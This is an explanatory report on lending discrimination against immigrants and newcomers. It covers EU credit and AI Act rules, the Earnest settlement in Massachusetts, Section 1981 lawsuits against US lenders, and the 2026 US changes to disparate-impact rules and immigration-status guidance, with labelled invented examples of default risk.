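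Article 6 of the directive does not protect people without legal residence, and the directive does not apply to mortgages, which a separate directive covers. It helps newcomers in other ways. Lenders must assess income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and a consumer assessed by automated means can ask for an explanation and a human review. Finnish lenders must now generally give written reasons for a refusal on request. Credit databases must also be open to lenders from other member states on equal terms, so a Finnish lender could look up a Spaniard's history in Spain, but no such rule helps an applicant whose credit history is in the Philippines.

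### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. The Act's duties for these high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The duty most relevant to thin files is that training data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom a lender will use the system. A bank that scores newcomers with a model trained only on long-term residents would have difficulty meeting this duty. A bank that has always refused newcomers would also have difficulty fixing the problem, because of selective labels. Companies that develop these systems must also look for bias that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law, and may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to do so under strict conditions. If the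 developer could lawfully collect data on ethnic origin, an audit like that of Coots and colleagues would not have to guess it from surnames. Lenders must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system.

The Act does not itself ban the use of any trait. Nationality matters under it because of other laws, so Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive also widens what developers have to check for. Systems already in use before December 2027 have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not those that merely carry out rules written by people. A table of points that someone filled in by hand from group averages, like the invented scorecard above, might therefore fall outside the Act, even though it can discriminate more openly than a machine-learning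 model.

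## Automatic refusal by immigration status: the Earnest settlement in Massachusetts

The new European directive requires lenders that reject people because of their nationality to justify doing so. In the United States, a state attorney general challenged a similar refusal rule in 2025. Until 30 June 2023, the student lender Earnest Operations automatically refused every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card.

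In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about this rule and several other practices. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that Earnest and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office filed in court in place of a lawsuit, contains the state's allegations about how Earnest's system worked. Earnest denied them, and no court has ruled on them.

### Knockout rules, scores and staff

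Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and making new ones in 2019. It also offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020. According to the state, applications generally went through three automated stages.

At the first stage, "prescreen decline", the software automatically refused anyone who failed a knockout rule, such as the green card requirement. It did so before they had completed an application, so Earnest knew nothing about their ability to repay. The second stage, "quick decline", used further knockout rules and a quick score. Applicants who passed both stages got a "risk score", used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate.

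Until 2018, individual Earnest employees overrode the models on approval and price, although the company's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. Employees had a five-page list of factors to consider and no instructions on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score did not support. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. It did not mention any discretion over the green card rule, so Earnest would apparently have refused a surgeon on a work visa just as it would someone with no income.

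Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. The company later built its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions. A model trained that way learns whom the lender used to accept, which may have little to do with who repaid.

### The default rate of an applicant's college

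The scorecard also gave points for the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college. It is the share of the college's former students who default on their federal loans within a set period. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017. The state alleged that the variable had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Suppose that at each of two colleges, 4% of graduates and 20% of dropouts default on their loans. Half of the borrowers at the first college graduate, so its overall default rate is 12%. At the second, 95% graduate and the rate is 4.8%. A graduate of either college has a 4% risk of default, but a lender that scores applicants by their college's default rate would give the graduate of the first a lower score because more of their classmates dropped out. If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges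 like the first, that rate is partly a proxy for race.

The college's rate may still be useful to a lender, since graduates of a weak college may earn less. But a refinancing lender can see what the applicant earns and how she has repaid the loan so far. The Finnish tribunal made a similar objection to scoring by mother tongue.

### What the state alleged and what Earnest must do

The state argued that Earnest had broken Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts law against unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by violating the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That act bans discrimination by national origin but does not mention immigration status, and Regulation B lets lenders consider status. The state therefore made a disparate impact argument, alleging that the green card rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. The assurance contains no figures on how many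 people Earnest refused under the rule or where they came from, which the state would probably have needed in court.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending standards, but the officer allegedly never received a certificate. The attorney general further alleged that the letters explaining refusals were sometimes wrong, because employees had to choose reasons from a menu that left out some of the variables in the models, including the Cohort Default Rate.

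The $2.5 million goes to the state. The attorney general decides how to use it and may give some to consumers. The settlement does not divide the sum among the allegations, so it does not show how much was for the green card rule.

Earnest must now test its models and knockout rules for compliance with fair lending law every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of these models and rules, appoint a team to oversee the testing, and let staff report concerns about bias without reprisal. It must give the state a written report on its first review, then annual reports for three years. It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank.

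The settlement also ends the green card rule and forbids any model that would replicate it. The wording covers automatic disqualification before the full assessment, so Earnest still seems free to consider a work permit's expiry date as one factor among many.

### What a status rule could catch

Lenders have good reason to care how long a borrower can stay in the United States, since student loans often run for ten years. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a federal programme that began in 2012, protects some people who came to the country as children from deportation and gives them work permits that they must renew every two years. A borrower who loses the permit loses the right to work, and an American lender will struggle to collect from someone who has left the country. According to the law firm Venable (2017), a bank argued in an early lawsuit that DACA status is temporary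 and that this makes the risk especially acute on loans without collateral.

The size of this risk depends on the applicant. If *q* is the chance that she loses her status during the loan, her overall default risk is

*p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*₀ + *q* × *d*

where *p*₀ is her risk if she keeps the status and *d* is her risk if she loses it. Suppose that half of the people who lose their status default. For the invented lender that breaks even at a 14.3% risk, the table shows how large *q* can be before a loan stops paying.

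| Default risk if she keeps her status | Highest acceptable chance of losing it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% |

If 3% of such borrowers lose their status each year, about 6% lose it within two years, 14% within five and 26% within ten. The lender should therefore offer the applicant with a 5% risk a five-year loan but not a ten-year one, and the applicant with a 10% risk only a two-year loan. This assumes that each applicant's other risk, and the lender's gain and loss, do not change with the length of the loan. Under its rule, Earnest would have refused both applicants a loan of any length.

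DACA borrowers also share a risk that the formula leaves out, because a court or a president could end the programme for everyone at once. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held it unlawful for new applicants but let current recipients keep their status while the litigation continued (CU Times, 2025). A lender with 1,000 such loans might see no losses from this cause for years and then many in one month. This risk is a reason to limit the number of such loans, which a lender can do without refusing every DACA applicant.

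A green card is also a rough measure of the right to stay. Refugees can stay indefinitely but do not have one when they arrive. People who have recently married a citizen first get a conditional green card that lasts two years, and later apply to make their residence permanent. A Michigan credit union refused a Canadian citizen because of the expiry date on her green card, according to the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF, 2025), which sued on her behalf and blamed a basic misunderstanding of her status.

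Lenders can argue that such mistakes make a simple rule attractive. If training staff to read immigration documents costs $5,000 a year and a lender sees 50 such applicants, each worth $65 on average, the lender spends $5,000 to gain $3,250. The argument is weaker for a national lender, which would see more of these applicants, or for one that earns thousands of dollars per loan.

### What it throws away

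Lawsuits against other lenders show what kind of applicant a status rule can exclude. In *Camacho v. Alliant Credit Union* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the allegations of Yuliana Camacho, a DACA recipient since 2012. She alleges that she applied to Alliant in 2021 for a $43,000 car loan, with her husband, an American citizen, as co-signer. By her account, Alliant pre-approved the loan but refused it after learning her status, and its representative suggested that her husband apply alone. If her account is right, Alliant refused a loan that two people promised to repay and invited an application for the same loan with only one of them liable. A co-signer who is a citizen still owes the debt if the borrower has to leave the country, so the refusal did little to reduce the risk that might have justified it.

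Other applicants already had a repayment record. In 2022, Deyra Pamela Carranza Aguilar wanted to refinance a $17,000 car loan with OneAZ, an Arizona credit union. She said she had a job, a good income and a good credit rating, but a representative told her she would "probably be denied" because DACA needed renewing every two years, according to MALDEF's *Judge Grants Preliminary Approval of Class-Action Settlement in Discriminatory-Lending Lawsuit* (2026). MALDEF (2025) alleges that in January 2024 the Credit Union of Georgia barred lending to anyone without citizenship or a green card, and then refused a DACA recipient a second car loan. If it had also made her first loan, its own record of her payments was better evidence about her than any credit score.

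A refusal rule can conflict with a lender's own marketing. Harborstone, a credit union in Washington state, told an applicant named Paredes Garcia in writing that it did not accept his type of Social Security number for financing. It then sent him 48 pre-approved loan offers, according to his account in *Garcia v. Harborstone Credit Union* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington.

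Refused applicants who are good risks may borrow from another lender, which then earns the interest. After Spokane Teachers Credit Union turned down Ana Ayala's application for a $19,800 car loan, CU Times reports, she got one elsewhere at a higher rate.

### Why the model never learns

A knockout rule creates an extreme case of selective labels. When a model refuses people for a high risk score, the lender still has their applications and can estimate how they would have repaid or compare them with similar people it accepted. Earnest's rule refused people before they completed the full application, so the company lacked even their incomes. Neither retraining the model nor auditing the company's loans could have shown whether the rule was justified. This makes the requirement to test knockout rules separately from models one of the most useful terms of the settlement.

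Some lenders do not know how many people they have turned away. OneAZ's representative took no further action on Aguilar's request. Ruben Juarez, a DACA recipient who wanted to refinance his student loans, sued the online lender SoFi in 2020 because its website had not let him submit an application. His lawsuit led to a settlement, but it did not cover him because SoFi's call records did not include his phone enquiries.

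Lifting the rule lets lenders start learning how borrowers without green cards repay, but small lenders will learn slowly. The California credit union NuVision compensated only 34 people in one settlement, and credit unions with so few applicants would have to pool their results to get a reliable default rate. Neither the Massachusetts assurance nor the court rulings on the motions to dismiss in the Alliant and SoFi cases contain any figures on how these borrowers repay, so the lenders' claim that they are riskier is based on reasoning about their immigration status.

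### Suits under the Civil Rights Act of 1866

Private plaintiffs have mostly relied on a much older law than Massachusetts did. Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts read this as a ban on discrimination based on alienage, or noncitizenship. A plaintiff challenging a rule explicitly based on citizenship or immigration status does not need statistics on the rule's effects.

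Two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected all three of the main defences lenders have raised, in the Alliant case and in *Juarez v. Social Finance, Inc* (2021).

- **The newer law takes precedence.** Alliant argued that Congress had dealt with credit discrimination in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had chosen to leave out alienage. The judge answered that a lender can obey both laws by not discriminating on any ground in either.
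- **Regulation B allows it.** Both lenders pointed out that the regulation lets them ask about immigration status. The judges held that it does not let them refuse credit solely on that basis. The SoFi judge also worried that the regulation might conflict with Section 1981, but left the question open.
- **Status is different from alienage.** Both lenders said that they accepted some non-citizens, such as green card holders, and so did not discriminate against non-citizens as such. The judges replied that a rule which harms only some lawfully present immigrants still discriminates by alienage.

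These rulings only allowed the cases to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, and the Alliant judge noted that many of the cases the lender cited had been decided at later stages, on fuller evidence. Both lenders then settled, so neither court decided whether repayment data could justify such a rule. The reasoning also protects lawfully present immigrants much more than those without legal status who borrow with an ITIN.

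Lenders have won on narrower grounds. A federal appeals court ruled for Spokane Teachers Credit Union in April 2025 because Ayala had applied through a car dealer, not directly to the credit union. Other lenders have asked courts to send cases to private arbitration, which can prevent a class action. SoFi's settlement excluded most applicants bound by the company's arbitration agreement.

### What the suits cost

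Wells Fargo paid the most. Albarazi (2021), in *Wells Fargo's $20M DACA Discrimination Deals Win Final OK*, reports up to $13.73 million in cash for refused applicants and $5.5 million for their lawyers. Courthouse News' *Wells Fargo Settles Class Action Over Its Lending Policies for Immigrants* reports that at least 50,000 people were eligible under the larger of two settlements.

Other lenders have paid far less. The SoFi figures below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Juarez v. Social Finance, Inc* (2022). The NuVision figures come from MALDEF's *Judge Grants Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement in Discriminatory Lending Lawsuit* (2025), and those for Kinecta, another credit union, come from MALDEF's *Judge Grants Final Approval of Class Action Settlement in Lending Discrimination Lawsuit* (2025).

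| Lender | Money for refused applicants | People | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoFi | $155,000 | about 690 | $3,000 per refusal in California, $1,000 elsewhere, for those who claim |
| NuVision | $108,800 | 34 | $3,200 each |
| Kinecta | $77,500 | 31 | $2,500 each |

OneAZ agreed in 2026 to a $100,000 fund, of which $63,500 goes to the applicants it refused. Californians tend to get more because the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act lists immigration status as a protected characteristic.

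Legal fees can exceed the compensation paid to applicants. SoFi agreed not to oppose a request for up to $300,000 in fees, nearly twice what it set aside for applicants. These fees do not fall in proportion to the number of people refused, so a small lender can pay a great deal for each person it refused.

If each refusal costs the lender an amount *C* in compensation, the break-even formula becomes

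*p* < (*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *L*)

If a $35,000 car loan earns $4,000 when repaid and loses $14,000 when not, a lender with no legal costs breaks even at a default risk of 22%. If the lender had to pay $3,200 for every refusal, as NuVision did, it would do better to accept anyone with a risk under 40%. Most lenders that automatically refuse applicants by immigration status never face a lawsuit, however. MALDEF filed 22 in the eight years to August 2025, in a country with thousands of banks and credit unions. If only one refusal in ten led to such a payment, the break-even risk would be 24%. For most lenders, the profit they forgo on good applicants probably matters more than the legal bill.

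Settlements usually change the rule as well. SoFi agreed to assess DACA recipients and conditional residents on the same terms as citizens. Discover also changed its policy but maintained that it had complied with the law, according to MALDEF's *Discover Agrees to Settle Class Action Lending Discrimination Suit* (2024).

### Narrower rules

A lender could try to drop the blanket refusal but keep the protection, as SoFi did in December 2019, when it began accepting DACA recipients who applied by telephone with a citizen or green card holder as co-signer. Citizens faced neither condition, and the settlement also covered people SoFi refused under this policy.

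Municipal Credit Union in New York matched the length of the loan to the applicant's status. According to MALDEF (2025), it approved Jose Uri Perez Fernandez for a five-year car loan, withdrew the approval when it saw "Limited-Term" on his driving licence, and offered him two years instead, with an extension to five if he became a permanent resident. In the example above, a careful lender would do roughly the same for an applicant with a 10% risk, but not for one with a 5% risk. The credit union seems to have shortened the loan because of his status alone, after it had already judged him creditworthy for five years. He sued under Section 1981, and the case, *Perez Fernandez v. Municipal Credit Union*, was still open in February 2026 (Beaudoin, 2026).

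The outcome matters more now that federal guidance from June 2026 tells lenders that they may, and sometimes must, consider immigration status, as Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Guidance Stating That Immigration and Citizenship Status Should Be Considered* (2026) explains. Lenders still face new suits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Roca Hernandez v. KeyBank* describes one against a KeyBank subsidiary that, like Earnest, refinances student loans. Place's *Truist sued for denying loan to DACA recipient* (2026) reports that a man born in Honduras sued Truist, a large bank, in June 2026 over a motorcycle loan it had refused him two years earlier. His lawyer said that many other lenders were open to the same claim.

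## The American rules of 2026 on immigration status and disparate impact

While immigrants were suing lenders that had refused them, five federal agencies told lenders during 2026 that they may consider an applicant's immigration status, and in some circumstances should or must. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main federal rule on credit discrimination, also abolished the effects test, the version of disparate impact in American credit rules. A model that scores immigrants inaccurately now carries less federal legal risk than it did a year ago, but its errors cost the lender as much as before.

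### National origin and immigration status

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the April rule that ended the effects test. Congress has never added citizenship or immigration status.

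Regulation B expressly lets a lender consider immigration status and any further information it needs to establish its "rights and remedies regarding repayment". The official commentary, which the CFPB quoted in the Federal Register in June 2026, gives the example of a lender that distinguishes a long-time permanent resident from a student on a temporary visa. A scoring model may not use national origin, however, so it can include a variable for visa type but not one for country of birth.

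Immigration status is hard to separate from nationality, because some statuses are open only to citizens of particular countries. The TN work visa is for Canadians and Mexicans, and the E-3 is for Australians. The government designates countries one at a time for Temporary Protected Status, which lets people stay when their home country is unsafe. A model with a separate weight for each of these statuses would in effect be scoring nationality. A lender can reduce the problem by replacing the visa type with facts that bear on repayment, such as how many months of work authorisation remain and whether the holder can renew it.

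In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), a case about hiring, the Supreme Court said that employment law forbids discrimination by citizenship when its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Courts have generally read credit law in line with employment law, but the CFPB's 2026 rule removes the effect part of this test from credit law.

### The effects test applied to a scoring model

The effects test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements shut out Black workers without predicting who would do the job well. The Federal Reserve Board put the test into Regulation B in 1977, where it stayed until July 2026.

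The test had three steps. In the first two, which are usual in disparate impact claims, the applicant showed a disproportionate effect and the lender showed a legitimate business need. Under the third, the practice was still unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need equally well by less harmful means.

Suppose that a card issuer's model counts length of American credit history, and that a Filipino applicant challenges it. The figures are invented.

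| Model | Filipino applicants accepted | Other applicants accepted | Accepted borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, with length of history | 50% | 80% | 5.0% |
| Without length of history | 65% | 81% | 6.5% |
| Current model plus foreign credit records | 66% | 80% | 4.9% |

The gap of 30 percentage points satisfies the first step. The lender can answer that length of credit history predicts repayment, because dropping it raises the default rate from 5.0% to 6.5%. For the same reason, the applicant cannot win by proposing that the lender drop the variable. But adding foreign credit records more than halves the gap without raising defaults. Unless the records cost more than they bring in, the lender would have had to explain why it didn't buy them.

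The test worked less well for immigrants than this suggests, because it compared people by national origin and not by where they grew up. Suppose a model accepts 80% of the comparison group, 80% of Filipino applicants who grew up in the United States, and 20% of Filipino newcomers. If the two Filipino groups are the same size, the test finds a gap of 30 points, although the gap for newcomers is 60. A newcomer from a country that sends the lender few applicants might not be able to show a statistically significant gap.

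Still, it was the main federal argument available against a neutral model. Massachusetts relied on it in its allegations about Earnest's green card rule.

### January: the withdrawn statement on non-citizens

In their *Joint Statement on Fair Lending and Credit Opportunities for Noncitizen Borrowers* (2023), the CFPB and the Department of Justice accepted that lenders may consider immigration status but warned against relying on it more than necessary. They said a blanket refusal to consider certain groups of non-citizens might break the law, because some people in the group may have credit scores or other circumstances that resolve the lender's concerns. Requiring unnecessary extra documents or in-person applications only from certain non-citizens might also break the law. The agencies also warned that the length of time someone has had a Social Security number could act as a proxy for citizenship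 or immigration status, and through it for national origin or race.

The warning about Social Security numbers was realistic. Cookson and colleagues identified immigrants using little more than the approximate year in which people got their numbers, and a lender's model could learn to do the same for numbers issued before mid-2011.

The agencies withdrew the statement on 12 January 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) explains that the statement's emphasis on legal risk might have given lenders the impression that the act limits their use of immigration status, and that "no such limitation exists". It adds that the age of a Social Security number can matter for checking identity and preventing money laundering, and that lenders may need to know more than an applicant's finances when the applicant has no lawful status or permission to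 work.

These reasons only partly address the 2023 warnings. A lender can use a Social Security number to confirm who someone is without using the number's age in a default-risk model. The claim that no limitation exists is also too broad, because Regulation B forbids using any information to discriminate on a protected ground, a rule the CFPB quotes in the same notice.

Withdrawing the 2023 statement changed little in law because it had never been binding. The agencies wrote that consumers' rights were unchanged and that lenders who had followed the statement could continue to do so. They took no position on Section 1981, the basis for most lawsuits by rejected non-citizens.

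### April: the end of the effects test

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to abolish the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the proposal. It adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

The CFPB bases its argument on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's mindset, provided that this also fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this standard because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for a prohibited reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful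 to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed trait, and the CFPB argues that this wording does not refer to consequences. The Federal Reserve Board had based the disparate impact test on committee reports from 1975 and 1976, including one in which senators wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB's view is that a committee report cannot add to a law something its text leaves out.

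The best reply comes from the same Supreme Court case, which held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans covers disparate impact, even though that section also uses the word "discriminate" and has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit act has no such exemption. Opponents also cite a clause in the credit act that bases punitive damages partly on how far the lender's violation was intentional, which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads the clause as distinguishing degrees of intent, such as recklessness and malice.

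The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that regulators under several administrations had for fifty years read the act to cover disparate impact. The appeals courts offer less support for that reading. By the CFPB's count, two have adopted it with little analysis of the act's text, and two have assumed it without deciding.

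Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims remains unsettled, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws in 2024. A judge could find that the act allows such claims regardless of Regulation B.

### What the rule means for models

Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy if they design or apply it intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. But a machine-learning model can combine neutral variables into a proxy for one nationality without anyone intending it. The lender would have had to justify that proxy under the effects test. Under the new rule, lenders could not be penalised for unintentional discrimination by automated algorithms or credit models, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

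Intent is harder to judge when a lender tests its model, learns that a variable does little except identify members of a protected group, and keeps using it. Continued use after such a finding might count as intentional discrimination. The CFPB declined to specify what evidence is enough to prove discrimination and left that to the courts. It also declined requests to state in the rule that lenders may keep estimating applicants' ethnicity to check their own compliance. A cautious lawyer might conclude that lenders are safest if they never test for bias. Following that advice would cost lenders money in markets with many immigrants, because the audits that reveal unfair treatment also reveal mispriced loans.

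Supporters of the rule argued that lenders have a strong incentive to find creditworthy borrowers and drop policies that exclude them needlessly, but evidence from two lenders casts doubt on this. The British high-cost lender seems to have lost profitable immigrant customers because of a bonus it kept paying, and Earnest's green card rule left it unable to notice such a loss.

The CFPB also argued that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race and other protected traits when they write their policies, and burdens developers of AI models that could widen access to credit. These problems are plausible, though GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that the CFPB expected the rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure but lacked the data to quantify the reduction.

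The April rule also restricts special credit programmes, which Regulation B lets lenders set up for groups that ordinary standards shut out. For-profit lenders may no longer reserve these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. A bank therefore can't run one only for Nigerian newcomers, but it can still offer a product to anyone with a short American credit file, because that criterion isn't a protected trait. The amended commentary still mentions customers' inexperience with credit as a reason to design new products.

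### May to August: a duty to consider status

On 19 May 2026 the president issued an executive order, "Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System", about the risks of extending credit and financial services to people the government could deport. Five agencies issued guidance in response within three months.

The CFPB's statement, which took effect on 8 June, concerns the Truth in Lending Act, a separate law that requires mortgage lenders and card issuers to check that customers can afford to repay. The CFPB wrote in the Federal Register that a lender relying on income from a US job may, and in some circumstances must, consider whether the applicant's immigration status threatens that income.

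The duty arises when the application or other records indicate that the applicant's ability to repay will change because of their status. The lender can disregard a change it could not reasonably have anticipated from those records. The CFPB's main example is an applicant who is neither lawfully present nor allowed to work. The lender may regard this applicant as subject to removal because the administration has said it will remove everyone in that position. Signs of unlawful presence might include an applicant's answer to a direct question or "atypical identification" such as an ITIN.

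The July guidance applies to more kinds of loan. The *Interagency Guidance on Lending to Individuals Not Legally Authorized to Work* (2026) describes such lending as a possible source of higher credit risk. It was issued by the OCC, FDIC and NCUA, which supervise national banks, many state banks and credit unions. The agencies ask lenders to consider whether a borrower could still repay after an interruption in work, and suggest reviewing payslips, tax returns or evidence of continuing work authorisation. They also suggest that a bank may treat such loans as weak when it sets aside money for losses, even if the borrowers are not behind on payments. Doing so would reduce the bank's earnings on those loans.

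The Federal Reserve followed on 13 August with a letter to the banks it supervises that covers mostly the same topics, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *Fed issues guidance on credit risks of lending to individuals not authorized* (2026).

The CFPB's statement has no legal force, and the bank supervisors presented their guidance as a reminder of existing obligations. In practice, a bank that these supervisors regularly visit can't treat the reminder as optional.

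### The lawsuits and the position in December

Opponents of the April rule have sued twice. *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the complaint that opened the first case on 27 May, accuses the CFPB of dismantling some of the act's fundamental protections. The plaintiffs are the National Fair Housing Alliance; Rise Economy, a California advocacy group; and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help companies test their models for discrimination.

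The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Judge Beryl Howell in Washington set deadlines for written arguments that run to 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and says that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

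The second case began on 29 October in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced it for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if they offered Black customers products at the same rates as white customers. The estimate does not subtract losses from defaults or cover immigrants as a group. Because the cases are in two districts, one judge could strike down the rule while the other upholds it.

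As of early December 2026, the amended Regulation B applies, and a ruling in the first case is unlikely before late January. The effects test still applies in two places outside the regulation.

Disparate-impact liability still applies to home loans because the Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination by national origin, to include it. The housing department proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that cannot change the Court's reading of the statute. The act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, but not ordinary credit cards, car loans or student loans.

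State law fills part of that gap. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and it singles out the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a practice with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. The CFPB's view of the federal act does not bind a state court interpreting a state law.

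### The regulators' risk argument

The regulators are concerned first about income. A borrower without permission to work can lose a job when the employer checks documents, may not find another lawful one, and may have to leave the country. The lender may then be unable to find the borrower or the car that secures the loan. The CFPB thinks ordinary financial checks may miss these risks, because the borrower's bank statements can look excellent on the day of the application.

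The argument about collateral is stronger for vehicle and boat loans than for mortgages. The July guidance mentions cars, recreational vehicles and boats, which a departing borrower can hide or take away. A house can't be moved, so if the borrower made a large deposit and the house has held its value, the lender may recover most of what it is owed even if the borrower is removed from the country. Yet the CFPB's June statement covers mortgages and not car loans, because Congress wrote the duty to check ability to repay mainly for mortgages and credit cards.

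The regulators also warn that losses may occur at the same time. Immigration enforcement can hit one area, employer or industry, so many borrowers may lose their income in the same month. Suppose a credit union has 1,000 loans to immigrant workers, and enforcement causes an average of 2% of the loans to default each year. If the borrowers work in many places and lose their jobs independently, the credit union can expect about 20 such defaults a year, and nearly always between 11 and 29.

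Now suppose that all 1,000 borrowers work at one meat-packing plant. Each year there is a 4% chance of a raid, after which half of them default. The credit union still averages 20 defaults a year, but it has 500 in a year with a raid and none in other years. At $600 a loan, it loses $300,000 in a raid year, against a long-run average of $12,000 a year. A small lender might not survive that loss, even if the loans were profitable over time.

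If the borrowers worked at 20 plants instead, with 50 at each, and raids were independent, a year with 100 or more defaults would happen less than once a century. Spreading the loans across plants solves most of the problem without refusing anyone for their status. A change in national policy could still affect every plant at once, so the lender would also need a cap on the total, as with DACA loans.

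### The replies

The lawyers who answered the regulators in July and later accept that immigration status can matter, but object that lenders can't easily tell whose status matters and how much. Immigration lawyer Dustin O'Quinn told Consumer Finance Monitor that temporary visas alone come in more than 30 categories. Someone who has worked for ten years on a skilled-worker visa and is applying for a green card has little in common with someone who depends on a humanitarian programme that may end next year. People without a visa may also lawfully stay, and sometimes work, while they wait for a decision on an application.

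Whether an applicant has an ITIN or a Social Security number is a poor guide to immigration status. The CFPB describes the ITIN as a document "typically" issued to people without proof of legal residency, but a visa holder's spouse may have one and be lawfully present. A worker whose temporary permit is about to expire will have a Social Security number.

The table shows why this matters for a model. It assumes that each applicant would have a 6% risk of default over a two-year loan if their household income were safe, and a 50% risk if they lost it. The figures are invented, and the lender breaks even at a 14.3% risk of default, as in the earlier examples.

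| Applicant | Identification | Chance of losing the income | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfully present wife of a citizen, relying on his salary | ITIN | 1% | 6.4% |
| Worker without authorisation | ITIN | 10% | 10.4% |
| Worker whose temporary permit may not be renewed | Social Security number | 20% | 14.8% |

A variable for having an ITIN would raise the estimated risk of the first two applicants and leave that of the third unchanged, although the third is the only one the lender should refuse. The variable would therefore make the risk estimates less accurate. The regulators could fairly answer that the CFPB suggested an ITIN only as a reason to look further. But looking further costs money, and a lender in a hurry may rely on the ITIN alone.

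John Culhane, also of Ballard Spahr, warned that drawing boundaries by the percentage of immigrants in an area could look very much like redlining, the practice of denying credit to particular areas because of who lives there. Under the July guidance, banks should watch for loans concentrated in markets, employers or industries that enforcement may hit, but they are not told to draw such boundaries. A bank could meet this by limiting how much it lends to workers at any one plant. If it marked down every applicant from a district where 40% of residents are immigrants, it would also penalise the citizens who live there, whose jobs would not be at risk from raids, and for home loans it would invite a claim under the Fair Housing Act.

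### What loan records show

Neither the CFPB's June statement nor the July guidance cites a default rate for any group of non-citizens, and the lawyers who replied did not cite one either. Both sides have reasoned from how immigration law works and have hardly examined how many of these borrowers fail to repay.

The best data on immigrants' repayment, from credit-file studies by the Federal Reserve Board and by Cookson and colleagues, is evidence against a general penalty. Immigrants with low and middling scores fell behind on payments less often than natives with the same scores. The immigrants studied had Social Security numbers, but many must have arrived on temporary visas, so marking them down for lacking permanent status would probably have made a lender's predictions less accurate.

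That evidence applies only partly to the present dispute, because the immigrants in the later study had all arrived by 2011 and the data end in December 2024, before the enforcement drive that worries the regulators. Some of them did leave the country, but people whom the government suddenly detains cannot pay off a card first, as people who plan a move can.

The regulators have ITIN borrowers most in mind, but beyond Experian's endorsement there is little public evidence about how often these borrowers default. Some lenders offer them mortgages, car loans and unsecured credit, presumably without expecting to lose money. That is weak evidence about default, because a lender can charge a rate high enough to cover heavy losses.

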